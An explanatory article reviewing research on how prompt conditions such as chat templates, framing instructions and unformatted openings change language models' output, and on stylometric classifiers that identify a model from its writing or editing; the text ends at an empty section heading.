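# How prompt conditions affect the style and expressed values of language models

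## What a prompt condition is and how it can change a model's answers

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The same model, unaltered, can show a recognisable style or favour certain values under one kind of prompt but not under another, although people tend to speak of each chatbot as having its own way of writing and its own priorities. This makes it harder to describe a model by testing it, because the prompt used in the test can affect the result.

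A stylistic signature is the set of measurable features of wording, syntax, format or topic that distinguish one model's text from another's. Expressed values are the priorities stated or acted on in a model's output, whether or not the model holds them internally.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Given a stretch of text, a model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the cycle until the answer is complete. At a setting called temperature, a value of zero makes the software always pick the most probable token, while a higher value makes it sample at random, so it sometimes picks a less probable one. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an early pick can affect the whole answer. For example, a reply that happens to open with a joke will probably contain more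 jokes.

Developers shape these probabilities in two stages. In pre-training, they have the model predict the continuations of a very large collection of books, code, web pages and forum threads. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the result a "base model". A base model has no fixed speaker. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that it needs some model of the person talking to continue a politician's speech or a forum quarrel convincingly, so it learns to produce many personas, or characters with their own manner and dispositions. In post-training, developers supply dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the model until the assistant's replies are closer to what they want. According to the same paper, this refines one of the many characters, called the Assistant persona, which is helpful by default.

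After post-training, the model still only continues a sequence of tokens. According to *Chat templates*, a Hugging Face guide for programmers, the exchange looks like a conversation because the chat template uses fixed markers to divide the input into system, user and assistant turns. The last marker usually opens the assistant's turn. If a programmer leaves it out, some models continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Two chat models built on the same base model can need different markers, and the wrong ones make performance drastically worse.

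The system turn holds the system prompt, the instructions that a developer or deployer places before the conversation. In Hugging Face's example, the system prompt is an instruction to reply as a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model explains in thick pirate dialect that the answer is none, although the question doesn't mention pirates.

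### Variation between repeats and variation between prompts

In that example, the helicopter question is the subject of the test, and the prompt condition is everything else in the input, including the chat format, system prompt, task framing, language, and any earlier turns. This division depends on the tester's purpose. Someone studying how well a model keeps up a role would treat the pirate instruction as the subject and the helicopter question as incidental. A probe is a prompt, or a set of prompts of one kind, that a tester uses to find out how a model behaves. Every probe has a prompt condition, even if its designer gave the condition no thought.

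A model may give different answers because sampling is random or because a change to the prompt has changed the probabilities of its answers, and these two causes are easy to confuse. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) treats each response as one draw from a distribution. In its method, the tester fixes the prompt and all settings, runs the prompt many times in fresh sessions, and tabulates how often each kind of answer appears. The tester then changes the prompt, repeats the process, and measures how much the frequencies differ. One of the paper's measures, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of frequencies. It is zero when the frequencies match and one when the two sets have no kind of answer in common.

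*LLMbench* (2026), a tool for the close reading of model output, also has separate modes for sending an identical prompt three to twenty times and for making small changes to its wording.

How much a model's answers to a repeated prompt vary depends heavily on the task. For *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers asked a model 20 opinion-survey questions under five personas each, 50 times per combination. In 57 of the 100 combinations, the model gave the same answer all 50 times. Open-ended writing leaves far more room for variation. Fifty identical answers to one prompt are good evidence about that prompt, but they don't show how the model would answer a different one.

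### An experiment with four frames

In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues tested the effect of prompt conditions on natural language inference, a task in which a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses a label. The correct label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it conflicts with the premise, and "neutral" if the premise does not settle whether the hypothesis is true. The items came from SNLI, a standard collection with known correct labels.

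Three small models were given each item under four instructions. The sentence pair, system prompt, permitted labels and output format stayed the same. The baseline instruction asked for the relation between the sentences. An entailment frame told the model to focus on whether the premise gives enough support to make the hypothesis true, a contradiction frame on whether it contains information that makes the hypothesis false, and an uncertainty frame on whether it leaves the hypothesis undetermined. The shifts below are percentage-point changes from the baseline in how often a model chose the label that a frame points to.

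| Model | Items whose label differed between frames | Entailment frame: shift to "entailment" | Contradiction frame: shift to "contradiction" | Uncertainty frame: shift to "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 57.0% | +23.8 | +13.4 | +26.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.4% | +0.2 | +8.0 | +16.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0% | −4.6 | +10.4 | +23.6 |

Most label changes are in the direction the frame suggests. The exception is the entailment frame, which left Qwen's entailment rate unchanged and slightly lowered Mistral's. The models also differ in the share of items that changed label, and the 95% intervals for those shares do not overlap.

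Changing the prompt condition can have a large effect on a single score. Mistral correctly labelled 18.7% of the true contradictions under the baseline instruction, 45.2% under the contradiction frame and 1.2% under the uncertainty frame. A tester who used only the uncertainty frame would have concluded that the model can hardly recognise contradictions.

The experiment measured labels on sentence pairs, which are very different from style or values, and the frames are close to instructions about what to look for. Still, the labels mostly moved in one direction, whereas sampling noise alone would have scattered them in every direction. The experiment doesn't show how the prompt produces the change.

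### Response modes and the mixture formula

One account holds that a model has a limited number of recurrent ways of responding and that the prompt affects which of them comes up. A response mode, in this sense, is a recurrent pattern of style, content and values that a model produces across many samples when the context calls it up. The account has a compact mathematical form:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over modes of P(mode | prompt) × P(answer | mode, prompt)

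The probability of an answer is the sum, over all modes, of the chance that this prompt calls up the mode times the chance that the mode then produces the answer. The idea goes back at least to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie and colleagues, 2021), which proposed that a model infers a hidden concept behind the examples in its prompt and averages its predictions over the concepts that fit. *PICLe* (2024) uses the same formula with personas in place of concepts.

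As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model has a plain mode A and a whimsical mode B, and an ordinary prompt leads to B only 5% of the time. A certain phrase occurs in 2% of A's answers and 60% of B's. Its overall frequency is then 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.049, or 4.9%. About 61% of the answers containing the phrase come from mode B, even though B produces only 5% of all answers.

Suppose the prompt also includes a context that is twenty times as probable alongside B as alongside A, a likelihood ratio of 20. This multiplies the odds of B against A by 20, from 1:19 to 20:19, and raises the probability of B from 5% to about 51%. The phrase now appears in 0.49 × 0.02 + 0.51 × 0.60 of answers, or about 32%. That is more than six times as often as before, although neither mode has changed.

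The formula is a rule of probability, so it holds however a model's answers are sorted into categories and proves nothing on its own. The empirical claim is that a few modes account for most of the model's behaviour, and that each keeps roughly the same character from prompt to prompt while its weight changes. This claim does not require a separate mechanism for each mode. *R²A* (2026) splits a model's behaviour into selecting a persona and then realising it, but presents the split as a functional description that need not match separate modules in the model.

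### Two rival readings

A sceptic can accept every observation so far without concluding that the model has modes. The gradual reading is that a playful context makes each answer somewhat more playful by nudging many word choices at once, not by switching the model into a playful mode. The noise reading is that the tester has mostly been watching random variation.

Noise matters because it can make two batches of answers from the same condition look as if they came from different ones. In the invented example, the phrase has a true frequency of 4.9% under the ordinary prompt. A batch of 20 answers has about a 37% chance of not containing it and about a 7% chance of containing it three or more times. Practitioners interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) described this problem in their own work. One called it "a huge problem" that a single output from one model could just as well have come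 from another. Another had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand, hundreds of times, to look for rare behaviour.

More repeats will usually show whether a difference is noise. Separating modes from gradual change is harder. If modes exist, their features should occur together in repeated samples. Suppose the invented mode B has a second phrase with the same frequencies as the first, and the two occur independently within each mode. Under the ordinary prompt, both phrases then appear together in about 1.8% of answers. If all answers came from a single mode in which each phrase had its 4.9% chance independently, the figure would be 0.24%. Such co-occurrence is good evidence of a hidden variable, but that variable could vary continuously from answer to answer. Evidence for separate modes should also include a scarcity of intermediate answers.

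Clusters in real model answers have been hard to identify reliably. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, ran a close variant of the test on 15 newer models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The weaver appeared in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket, and there were many rarer images. These shares overlap because some answers offered several metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran clustering algorithms on the answers to this and eleven similar prompts, and found between 4 and 52 clusters per topic, depending on the topic, the algorithm and its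 settings. The number of clusters alone is therefore weak evidence for modes, and it helps to say in advance which features should go together. Both studies also pooled many models, so they reveal little about the modes of any single model.

Sudden switches are a second sign. Line up contexts that each favour the invented mode B by a further factor of 20, and its share runs 0.3%, 5%, 51%, 95%, 99.8%: slow, then abrupt, then slow again. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found this shape in a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They filled the context with more and more sample exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions in keeping with a persona that the model seldom produces by default, then measured the probability that its next answer would fit too. Their equation for the effect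 of context is

log odds of the persona = b + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples, b reflects the starting odds, γ is the strength of each example, and α discounts later examples so that each adds less than the one before. With a further term for direct interventions on the network, its predictions correlated at 0.98 with measurements held back from the fitting.

That fit is impressive, but it does not rule out the gradual reading. Bigelow and colleagues allowed for only two concepts, the persona and its absence, and fitted their equation to averages. A 50% probability on a yes-or-no answer could come from two competing modes or from a single tendency that has moved halfway. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports a related measurement with a similar weakness. Researchers ran text written in a role back through a model under a plain assistant prompt and recorded how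 improbable each token was. The average improbability fell steadily as the text accumulated, which they offered as support for an admittedly speculative account in which the model updates towards the role. But they plotted a running average from the first token onwards, which would make even an abrupt switch look gradual.

There is also direct evidence that language models do not update by Bayes' rule. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether models satisfy the martingale property, which Bayesian updating requires. When the order of the data carries no information, a system that updates by Bayes' rule should not, on average, change its predictions after taking in more data drawn from those predictions. They found violations across three experiments and concluded that learning from context is not Bayesian. If they are right,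 the likelihood ratio of 20 in the example is at best an approximation to what a context does. Models could still have modes, since a model might move between recurrent ways of responding by some other rule.

The remaining test is whether the same cluster of phrases and topics returns when the prompt is worded differently. Suppose ten people each write their own whimsical prompt. If whimsy is a mode, the cluster should appear in all ten sets of answers, more often in some than in others. If the change is gradual, each wording would produce its own blend. If the cluster is noise, it would not recur even in new samples from the original prompt. Kim and colleagues cannot run this test on their own results because they wrote only one instruction for each frame, and they list the small number of hand-written prompts among their limitations. Their labels changed in response to particular sentences,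 and other sentences with the same meaning might have had a larger or smaller effect.

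## Open-weight models with and without the chat format

Kim and colleagues changed only one sentence of the instruction. Removing the chat format is a far bigger change, because without its markers nothing in the input marks it as a conversation. In Together AI's *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), Kwon and Zou describe what sixteen models write without the chat format when the text doesn't set a topic either.

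All sixteen are open-weight models, meaning their developers have published the trained parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can run them and control their exact input. Closed models such as Claude are usually available only through services that add the chat template automatically, so Kwon and Zou could not test them. One of the two researchers works for Together AI, which sells model hosting. The company has no obvious stake in which models write about which topics, and the pair released all their samples and code, so others can check the counts.

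### How the study worked

The models belong to four families: GPT-OSS from OpenAI (two models), DeepSeek (two), Llama from Meta (five) and Qwen from Alibaba (seven). All of them had been through post-training. For each of the 256,000 samples, the software picked one of 36 openings at random and the model continued it at a temperature of 1.0.

The openings came in six styles, with six in each: conversational fillers ("Actually,"), invitations to reason ("Let's think step by step."), vague statements of intention ("I want to learn about something."), vague questions ("Shall we explore something?"), beginnings of academic articles ("This paper discusses") and punctuation alone.

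Kwon and Zou used GPT-OSS-120B to label each sample with a broad subject, such as mathematics, and a narrower one, such as algebra. They had tried keyword extraction, which failed on proofs and code, and labelling by hand, which was costly and unreliable. Because GPT-OSS-120B was also one of the models they were testing, they had a Claude model and a Gemini model relabel 32,768 of the samples. All three models gave the same broad subject for 63% of these. Most disagreements were between neighbouring fields, such as medicine and biology, and the differences between families looked similar whichever model did the labelling.

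Models generating text without a chat format sometimes repeat a phrase over and over. This happened in 6.8% of the samples. Kwon and Zou excluded the repetitive text from the topic analysis and studied it separately.

### What each family wrote about

| Family | Distinctive content | Average length of a repeated phrase | Repetitive samples containing a polite phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | Programming (27.1%), mathematics (24.6%) | 42 characters | 26.9% |
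| Llama | Literature (9.1%) | 218 characters | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek | Religion (4.6%) | 143 characters | 0.6% |
| Qwen | Multiple-choice exam questions | 250 characters | 27.8% |

More than half of what GPT-OSS wrote was programming or mathematics, and it was more technical than the other families' work in those fields. A Claude model graded 68.2% of it as advanced or expert, meaning undergraduate level or above, while Llama and Qwen wrote mostly basic or intermediate material. The gap was smaller when a Gemini model graded the text. Families also differed within topics. For example, Llama's literary output included a lot of fantasy, while GPT-OSS wrote almost none.

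Each model's repetitive text was just as distinctive. Qwen got stuck repeating text in 10.3% of its samples and DeepSeek in 1.9%, though DeepSeek tended to get stuck sooner, after about 3,000 characters. GPT-OSS mostly repeated short formatting marks, such as those that open and close a block of code. Llama sometimes repeated links to social media accounts, and one sample contained links to real personal accounts.

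These differences are large enough that a simple classifier, given a numerical summary of a single sample, identified the right family 80.4% of the time. Always guessing Qwen would have been right 44% of the time if every model supplied the same number of samples. The classifier identified the exact model 49.6% of the time, and most of its mistakes were between models that differ only in size. Other classifiers can identify models from ordinary chat answers, so models are also recognisable with the chat format.

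Kwon and Zou also ran a version of the rewording test that Kim and colleagues could not run. They repeatedly split the openings into two halves, each with three openings of each style, and compared the resulting topics using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The average across families was 0.064, so the topics hardly depended on which openings of a given style the model received. This result and the sample size make noise an unlikely explanation for the differences between families.

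The style of the opening mattered more. Mathematics and programming ranked high after conversational fillers, invitations to reason and bare punctuation, while academic-style openings led to more text about medicine and biology. The percentages in the table therefore depend on the mix of styles Kwon and Zou chose, and a study with more academic openings would probably have found less programming.

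Differences between models of the same family are harder to establish. The topic distributions of the two GPT-OSS models diverged by about 0.06, while swapping one half of the openings for the other changed the GPT-OSS distribution by about 0.075, so the choice of openings affected the topics roughly as much as model size did.

### What the comparison with the chat format measured

In the chat format, the same openings often produce a short question about what the user wants. That is a sensible reply to someone who types only "Actually," but it has no topic to label. This would make it difficult to directly compare topic counts by family for the 36 openings in both formats, and Kwon and Zou did not report such a comparison.

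In an appendix, Kwon and Zou had fourteen models answer "Write a metaphor about time." 50 times each with the chat template and 50 times without it, following the set-up of *Artificial Hivemind*. They converted the answers to numerical form and plotted them in two dimensions. With the template, they report the same two main themes as that study, time as a river and time as a weaver. Without it, the points were more scattered and the metaphors more varied, with time as a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow.

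This experiment measured how much the pooled answers vary on one set task. It did not test whether the differences in topic between model families shrink or disappear in the chat format. The answers of all fourteen models could become more similar because each model becomes more repetitive, while smaller differences between the families remain.

The plot is weak evidence even about variety. It shows only the two directions in which the answers vary most. In a near-identical experiment in the chat format, Schaeffer and colleagues found that two such directions captured 25–41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the method of converting text to numbers. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics they tried, so removing the template might make less difference on topics where the answers are more varied to begin with.

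Two of the metaphors that Kwon and Zou list for the unformatted condition also appear in the chat format. Of the 750 chat answers that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from other models, 31 compared time to a currency and 7 to a shadow. Removing the template may make uncommon answers more frequent without creating new ones. This would follow from the mixture formula if the template changes the weights of existing modes, but a gradual change in every answer could also produce it.

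Some evidence suggests that models can differ in their topics within the chat format when the prompt asks for a topic. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), researchers invited three Claude models to talk about anything they liked. The most frequent topic word was "communication" for Claude Sonnet 4, "evolution" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and "liminal" for Claude Opus 4. The results changed when the researchers asked what the model would *most* like to talk about. All three models come from one developer, and inviting a model to choose a topic is different from prompting it with only "Actually," so these results can't fill the gap in Kwon and Zou's comparison.

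### Which part of the chat format matters

Removing a chat template takes away the special markers, role names, dialogue layout and often a system prompt, all at once. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) removed the format in stages. They measured variety by asking a model for ten responses to the same prompt, converting each response to numerical form and averaging the distance between every pair.

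The first experiment compared the full template with the bare instruction in five models on nine tasks. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers spread over different items, was the metric for the three tasks where models produced news, travel suggestions or book titles. The bare instruction gave more varied output in 41 of the 45 comparisons, and the four exceptions were spread over three models and four tasks. The effect was strongest for stories. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct completed short stories from the ROCStory collection, its score rose from 0.19 with the template to 0.38 without it.

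Yun and colleagues then tested three of the models with two formats between the full template and the bare instruction. The first kept the template's layout but replaced its special markers with meaningless ones, which made little difference. The second removed the markers and left only plain role labels for the user and the assistant. Variety increased but stayed well below the level for the bare instruction. Apparently, any prompt that looks like a dialogue has some of the full template's effect, even if its markers are unfamiliar to the model.

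The intermediate score for plain role labels is an average, so it can't show whether the labels switch some samples into another mode or change every sample slightly.

### Underlying tendencies or unfamiliar input

Together AI claims that a model's output without the chat format approximates its "learned generative prior before alignment and prompting take over". If so, the output would show what the model tends to write before post-training and instructions steer it.

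One objection is that developers did not train these models to work without the chat format. On the model's download page, *gpt-oss-120b*, OpenAI warns that GPT-OSS should be used only with its own chat format because it "will not work correctly otherwise". On this view, the pages of unrequested programming result from the wrong kind of input and reveal little about the model's tendencies in normal use.

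In another experiment that bears on this objection, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) a small base model, Llama-3.2-3B, either with the chat template or on plain instructions without markers. They measured variety on ELI5, a collection of everyday questions, and on ROCStory. They also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and IFEval, a test of following instructions.

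| Format in training | Format in testing | Variety, ELI5 | Variety, ROCStory | GSM8K score | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Chat template | 0.46 | 0.36 | 39.4% | 30.9% |
| Chat template | Bare instruction | 0.52 | 0.47 | 23.9% | 16.5% |
| Bare instruction | Bare instruction | 0.59 | 0.40 | 43.6% | 31.4% |
| None (base model) | Not given | Not given | Not given | 26.2% | 18.0% |

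The second row is closest to Kwon and Zou's condition. Its model was trained with the chat template and did much worse at mathematics and following instructions without it. The model in the third row was trained and tested without a template, and it did well. This supports the objection, because it shows that the drop in performance in the second row comes from the mismatch between training and testing.

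But the second row also gives Together AI's claim some support, because the fine-tuned model scored close to the base model on both tests when used without its chat template. Much of what fine-tuning added seems to have depended on the template. If that holds for larger models, their unformatted text is at least closer to what they learned in pre-training than their chat answers are.

Yun and colleagues say that the model trained on bare instructions was about as varied as the one trained with a template but tested without it. That is true on ELI5, where variety stayed high even though the training and testing formats matched. On ROCStory, however, matching the formats removed about two-thirds of the extra variety. Some of the variety in unformatted text may therefore come from unfamiliar input. Unfamiliarity alone is not enough, though, since the meaningless markers were also unfamiliar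 and barely increased variety.

The word "before" in Together AI's claim is harder to defend. Post-training changes a model's parameters, and leaving out the template does not change them back. Kwon and Zou's repetitive samples contain apparent traces of post-training. About 27% of those from GPT-OSS and 28% of those from Qwen included phrases such as "feel free to" or "let me know". In one, GPT-OSS alternated between thanking an imaginary partner and saying "you're welcome". Such a long loop of customer-service courtesy reads very much like the Assistant persona without a user, though models may have learned some of these phrases from letters and web pages in pre-training.

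Training data could also explain the topics. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, the pre-training data for GPT-OSS concentrated on science, technology, coding and general knowledge, and OpenAI then post-trained the models for reasoning. Either stage could explain the frequent programming and mathematics. Kwon and Zou suggest that Qwen's exam questions may likewise come from textbooks and exams in its training data. These explanations are compatible with a real tendency, since any tendency has a cause, but they count against treating the topics as interests or as anything the model would pursue in a conversation.

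The topics also don't show what a model is good at. Kwon and Zou had expected similar topics from each family because, they point out, all the models they tested are broadly competitive in mathematics and programming. A low share of mathematics in Llama's unformatted text is weak evidence of how well Llama solves equations when asked.

The repetitive answers of the chat format may also come from pre-training, which is a further difficulty with treating unformatted text as the true picture. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned a Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which used the topics or images they planned to test. The examples taught the model little more than how to answer such a request, but it still had a favourite image for four of the five test topics.

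The researchers then tried to change the model's favourite metaphors by adding one food metaphor for each topic, including a comparison of time to a sandwich. This did not work, and 48% of the model's metaphors about time still used a river. Five to seven copies of the same metaphor were enough to introduce a new image. Fortier and colleagues also report that suitable prompts make base models converge on favourite answers without fine-tuning. The river is therefore probably as much a product of pre-training as the rarer images that appear without a template.

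Kwon and Zou's data can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training, because every model in the study had been through both. Meta has published base versions of some Llama models, including the one that Fortier and colleagues used. Running the 36 openings through a base model and its post-trained counterpart would show how much of Llama's leaning towards literature existed before post-training.

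## Recognising a model by its style when it writes and when it edits

Kwon and Zou's classifier identified a model's family from text written without the chat format. A model's style is also recognisable in ordinary chat answers, even after considerable rewriting. It is much less recognisable when the model edits a text it was given or continues a conversation that another model began.

### How a stylistic classifier works

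To measure signatures, researchers send the same prompts to several models, label each answer with its source, and train a classifier on most of them. The classifier then guesses the source of the rest. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) explains that random guessing among m models is right 1/m of the time, so higher accuracy means that the models' texts differ systematically. Accuracy alone doesn't show how they differ.

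Some classifiers use features that researchers define in advance, such as sentence length or the frequency of each word. Logistic regression, a common method, multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Other classifiers are small language models that researchers fine-tune on the labelled answers. These are usually more accurate, but it is harder to tell which clues they use.

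In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a classifier to tell which of five chat models wrote an answer: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. They trained it on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on another 1,000 from each. The classifier named the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

Much of this signature is in the choice of words. Accuracy was 95.1% when Sun and colleagues removed punctuation and formatting, and still 88.9% when they also shuffled the remaining words. GPT-4o often used "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude more often used "according to" and "based on". Layout also helps identify a model, since accuracy was 73.1% when they replaced the text with a placeholder and kept only formatting such as headings, lists and bold type.

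Sampling settings don't explain the result. When a classifier had to tell apart answers that one model produced under different sampling methods, its accuracy was at most 59.6%, where chance was 50%. Training data matters far more. Fine-tuning two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues reduced a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart from 96.5% to 59.8%.

### What remains after rewriting

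Sun and colleagues also had another language model rewrite the answers of the five chat models, then trained a new classifier on each kind of rewritten text to identify the source model. Accuracy was 91.4% after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after summarising. These results show that information about the source survives rewriting, but not that a classifier trained on the original answers would recognise the source of a paraphrase.

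Changing the instructions made the models slightly harder to recognise. In a test with four small open-weight models, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when the prompt limited answers to one paragraph of 100 words. It fell to 91.4% when the prompt asked for plain text without formatting. Guessing at random would give 25%.

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) removed the clues to a model's identity step by step. They collected answers to 799 prompts from one newer model in each of eight families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, so guessing at random would identify the right model 12.5% of the time. They ran their main classifier, a logistic regression, on several groups of features separately and then on all of them together.

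| Version of the answers | Length, layout and punctuation | Words and letter sequences | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| Opening and closing words cut | 48.8% | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Formatting also removed | 41.9% | 72.5% | 71.9% |
| Capitals and punctuation also removed | 25.6% | 67.8% | 67.0% |
| Full paraphrase of the original | 48.1% | 68.2% | 71.9% |
| Full paraphrase, then all the cuts | 23.1% | 53.9% | 55.9% |

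Layout features are the most visible clues and the easiest to remove. Cutting and cleaning the text halved their accuracy. Paraphrasing hardly affected them but did more damage to the word features. After both treatments, the full classifier was still more than four times as accurate as chance.

Closely related models are harder to separate. Using all features, the classifier distinguished the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 61.4% of the time, where chance was 50%. Kwon and Zou also had difficulty separating models that differ only in size.

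### New prompts, tasks and languages

A signature learned from one set of prompts usually carries over to others. Modarres and colleagues drew their prompts from four collections, trained the classifier on three and tested it on the fourth. Accuracy averaged 75.5% and ranged from 67.9% to 84.2%, compared with 81.4% when the training data included all four collections. Sun and colleagues trained on one collection and tested on another, and got accuracies between 88.3% and 99.1%, though their classifier had only four models to choose from.

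The type of task makes a much larger difference. One of the four collections contained 40 prompts for each of five tasks, some of which leave the model more freedom than others. The classifier, trained on the other three collections, identified the model as follows:

| Task | Correct source named |
|---|---|
| Argument or advice | 95.3% |
| Creative writing | 87.8% |
| Explanation | 84.7% |
| Combining four supplied notes | 39.4% |
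| Rewriting a supplied passage | 35.9% |

Modarres and colleagues attribute the low figures for the last two tasks to the supplied content, which leaves models less room to differ. Another possible reason is that the classifier learned its weights from other collections, and the clues that identify a model in free writing may not identify it in a rewrite.

A further analysis suggests that some of the signature was present but hard to detect. The researchers converted each answer to numerical form and subtracted the average of all eight models' answers to the same prompt, which removes what the answers have in common. The subtraction raised accuracy from 30.3% to 48.8% on rewriting and from 26.3% to 53.1% on combining notes. This method requires an answer from every candidate model, so it can't identify the source of a single text.

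Accuracy also varied between models. The classifier correctly identified 75% of Claude Haiku 4.5's rewrites but only 12.5% of GPT-4.1's. Haiku may have a more distinctive style when rewriting, although its figure would also be high if the classifier attributed too many texts to Haiku.

The researchers also translated the prompts into Persian and Chinese. Accuracy was 86.4% in Persian and 83.6% in Chinese when they trained and tested in the same language, about the same as in English. It averaged 33.4% when they trained in one language and tested in another. They had to leave out the word features because texts in different languages share so few words, and their grammar features relied on software made for English. The models are therefore recognisable in all three languages, but many of the clues are specific to one language.

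### Writing compared with editing

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) studied editing on a much larger scale in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*. They compared models' text with human text, so their "footprint" refers to traits that models share and doesn't identify any one model.

The study used about 5,000 human texts and 40,000 by eight open-weight models, two each from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS families. The texts came from five domains: Wikipedia articles, WikiHow guides, abstracts of scientific papers on arXiv, Reddit answers and Reddit stories.

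For each text they computed 14 features. Several are simple measures of length, punctuation, vowels and consonants, and two are readability formulas. The two most important features describe vocabulary:

lexical diversity = number of different words / total number of words

entropy = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

Here p(w) is the share of the text that is the word w. Entropy is high when a text uses many different words about equally often. A text of eight words, all different, has a lexical diversity of 1 and an entropy of 3. If the text instead uses two words four times each, its lexical diversity is 0.25 and its entropy is 1.

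Logistic regression on these features separated human from AI-written text with 91.7% accuracy, where chance was 50%. On average, the AI-written texts were about two standard deviations higher than the human ones in lexical diversity and about one higher in entropy. To see which features mattered, Shan and colleagues shuffled the values of one feature at a time in the training data, retrained the classifier and measured how much accuracy fell. They did this for the pooled data, each domain and each model, 14 conditions in all. Lexical diversity was among the five most important features in 13 of them and entropy in 12.

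When the researchers divided the texts into four bands by length, lexical diversity was the most important feature in every band. This comparison matters because lexical diversity tends to fall as a text gets longer and words recur, so differences in length could have produced the overall result.

They also refitted the classifier 13 times, leaving out one of the eight models or one of the five domains each time. Ten of the 14 features kept the same sign in all 13 versions. For example, higher lexical diversity always counted as evidence of AI writing. The features' order of importance also changed little, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 between the versions that left out a model and 0.83 between those that left out a domain.

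These tests show that no single model or domain is responsible for the pooled pattern. They compare the features' weights and don't measure accuracy on the omitted model. Some of the agreement comes from overlap, since any two versions that each omit one model share the other six. When Shan and colleagues trained on each model or domain separately, the rankings agreed much less, with a median correlation of 0.43.

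GPT-OSS-120B was the clearest exception. The classifier distinguished its text from human writing only 79.5% of the time, and shuffling the lexical diversity values did not measurably change the classifier's accuracy. In a smaller test, entropy was not among the five most important features for either of two closed models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini. High lexical diversity is therefore the main sign of AI writing, and it is common but not universal.

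In the editing experiment, Qwen-2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B edited 1,000 of the human texts. The 31 editing prompts ranged from correcting grammar to adding detail, and each had three target amounts of change. After setting aside some texts for training classifiers, the researchers analysed 273,420 edited versions.

Effect sizes here are Cohen's d, the average change in a feature divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Editing raised lexical diversity slightly (d = 0.24) and lowered entropy (d = −0.28), whereas AI-written text is high in both. The effect on entropy depended on the request and the model. Entropy rose when the prompt asked for more detail (d = 0.47) and fell when it asked for concision (d = −0.61), and edits by GPT-OSS-120B raised it on average.

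Shan and colleagues instead name lexical density as the main mark of editing. Lexical density is the share of words that carry content, unlike "the" or "of". They report a very large fall (d = −3.10), but in their own breakdowns d ranges from −0.01 to 0.45 across types of edit and from −0.56 to 1.04 across domains. Groups with these values can't combine to give such a large fall, so the claim about lexical density is unreliable.

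Editing does leave traces. The researchers compared a classifier based on the 14 features with EditLens, an existing detector that works directly on the text. The table gives each classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random pair of texts, one of each kind, in the right order. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Texts to tell apart | 14 features | EditLens | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
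| Human and AI-written | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AI-edited and AI-written | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Human and AI-edited | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

On the 14 features, edited text is much closer to its human source than to AI writing. In a three-way test, the classifier misclassified 31.9% of edited texts as human writing and only 5.5% as AI writing. EditLens was far better at detecting that a model had edited a text at all, probably because it has access to the words themselves. None of the 14 features counts particular words, such as "notably", which was 27 times as frequent in edited text as in human text, or "consequently", which was about 21 times as frequent. The paper's title is therefore right about a consistent footprint in these features, but editing still has a recognisable vocabulary.

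Shan and colleagues count the model's scientific abstracts as AI-written, but their sample prompt for these asks the model to rephrase an existing abstract, which blurs the line between writing and editing. The results were still easy to tell from human abstracts (92.6%), so a model's style can remain easy to recognise when it rewrites a whole text.

### Continuing another model's conversation

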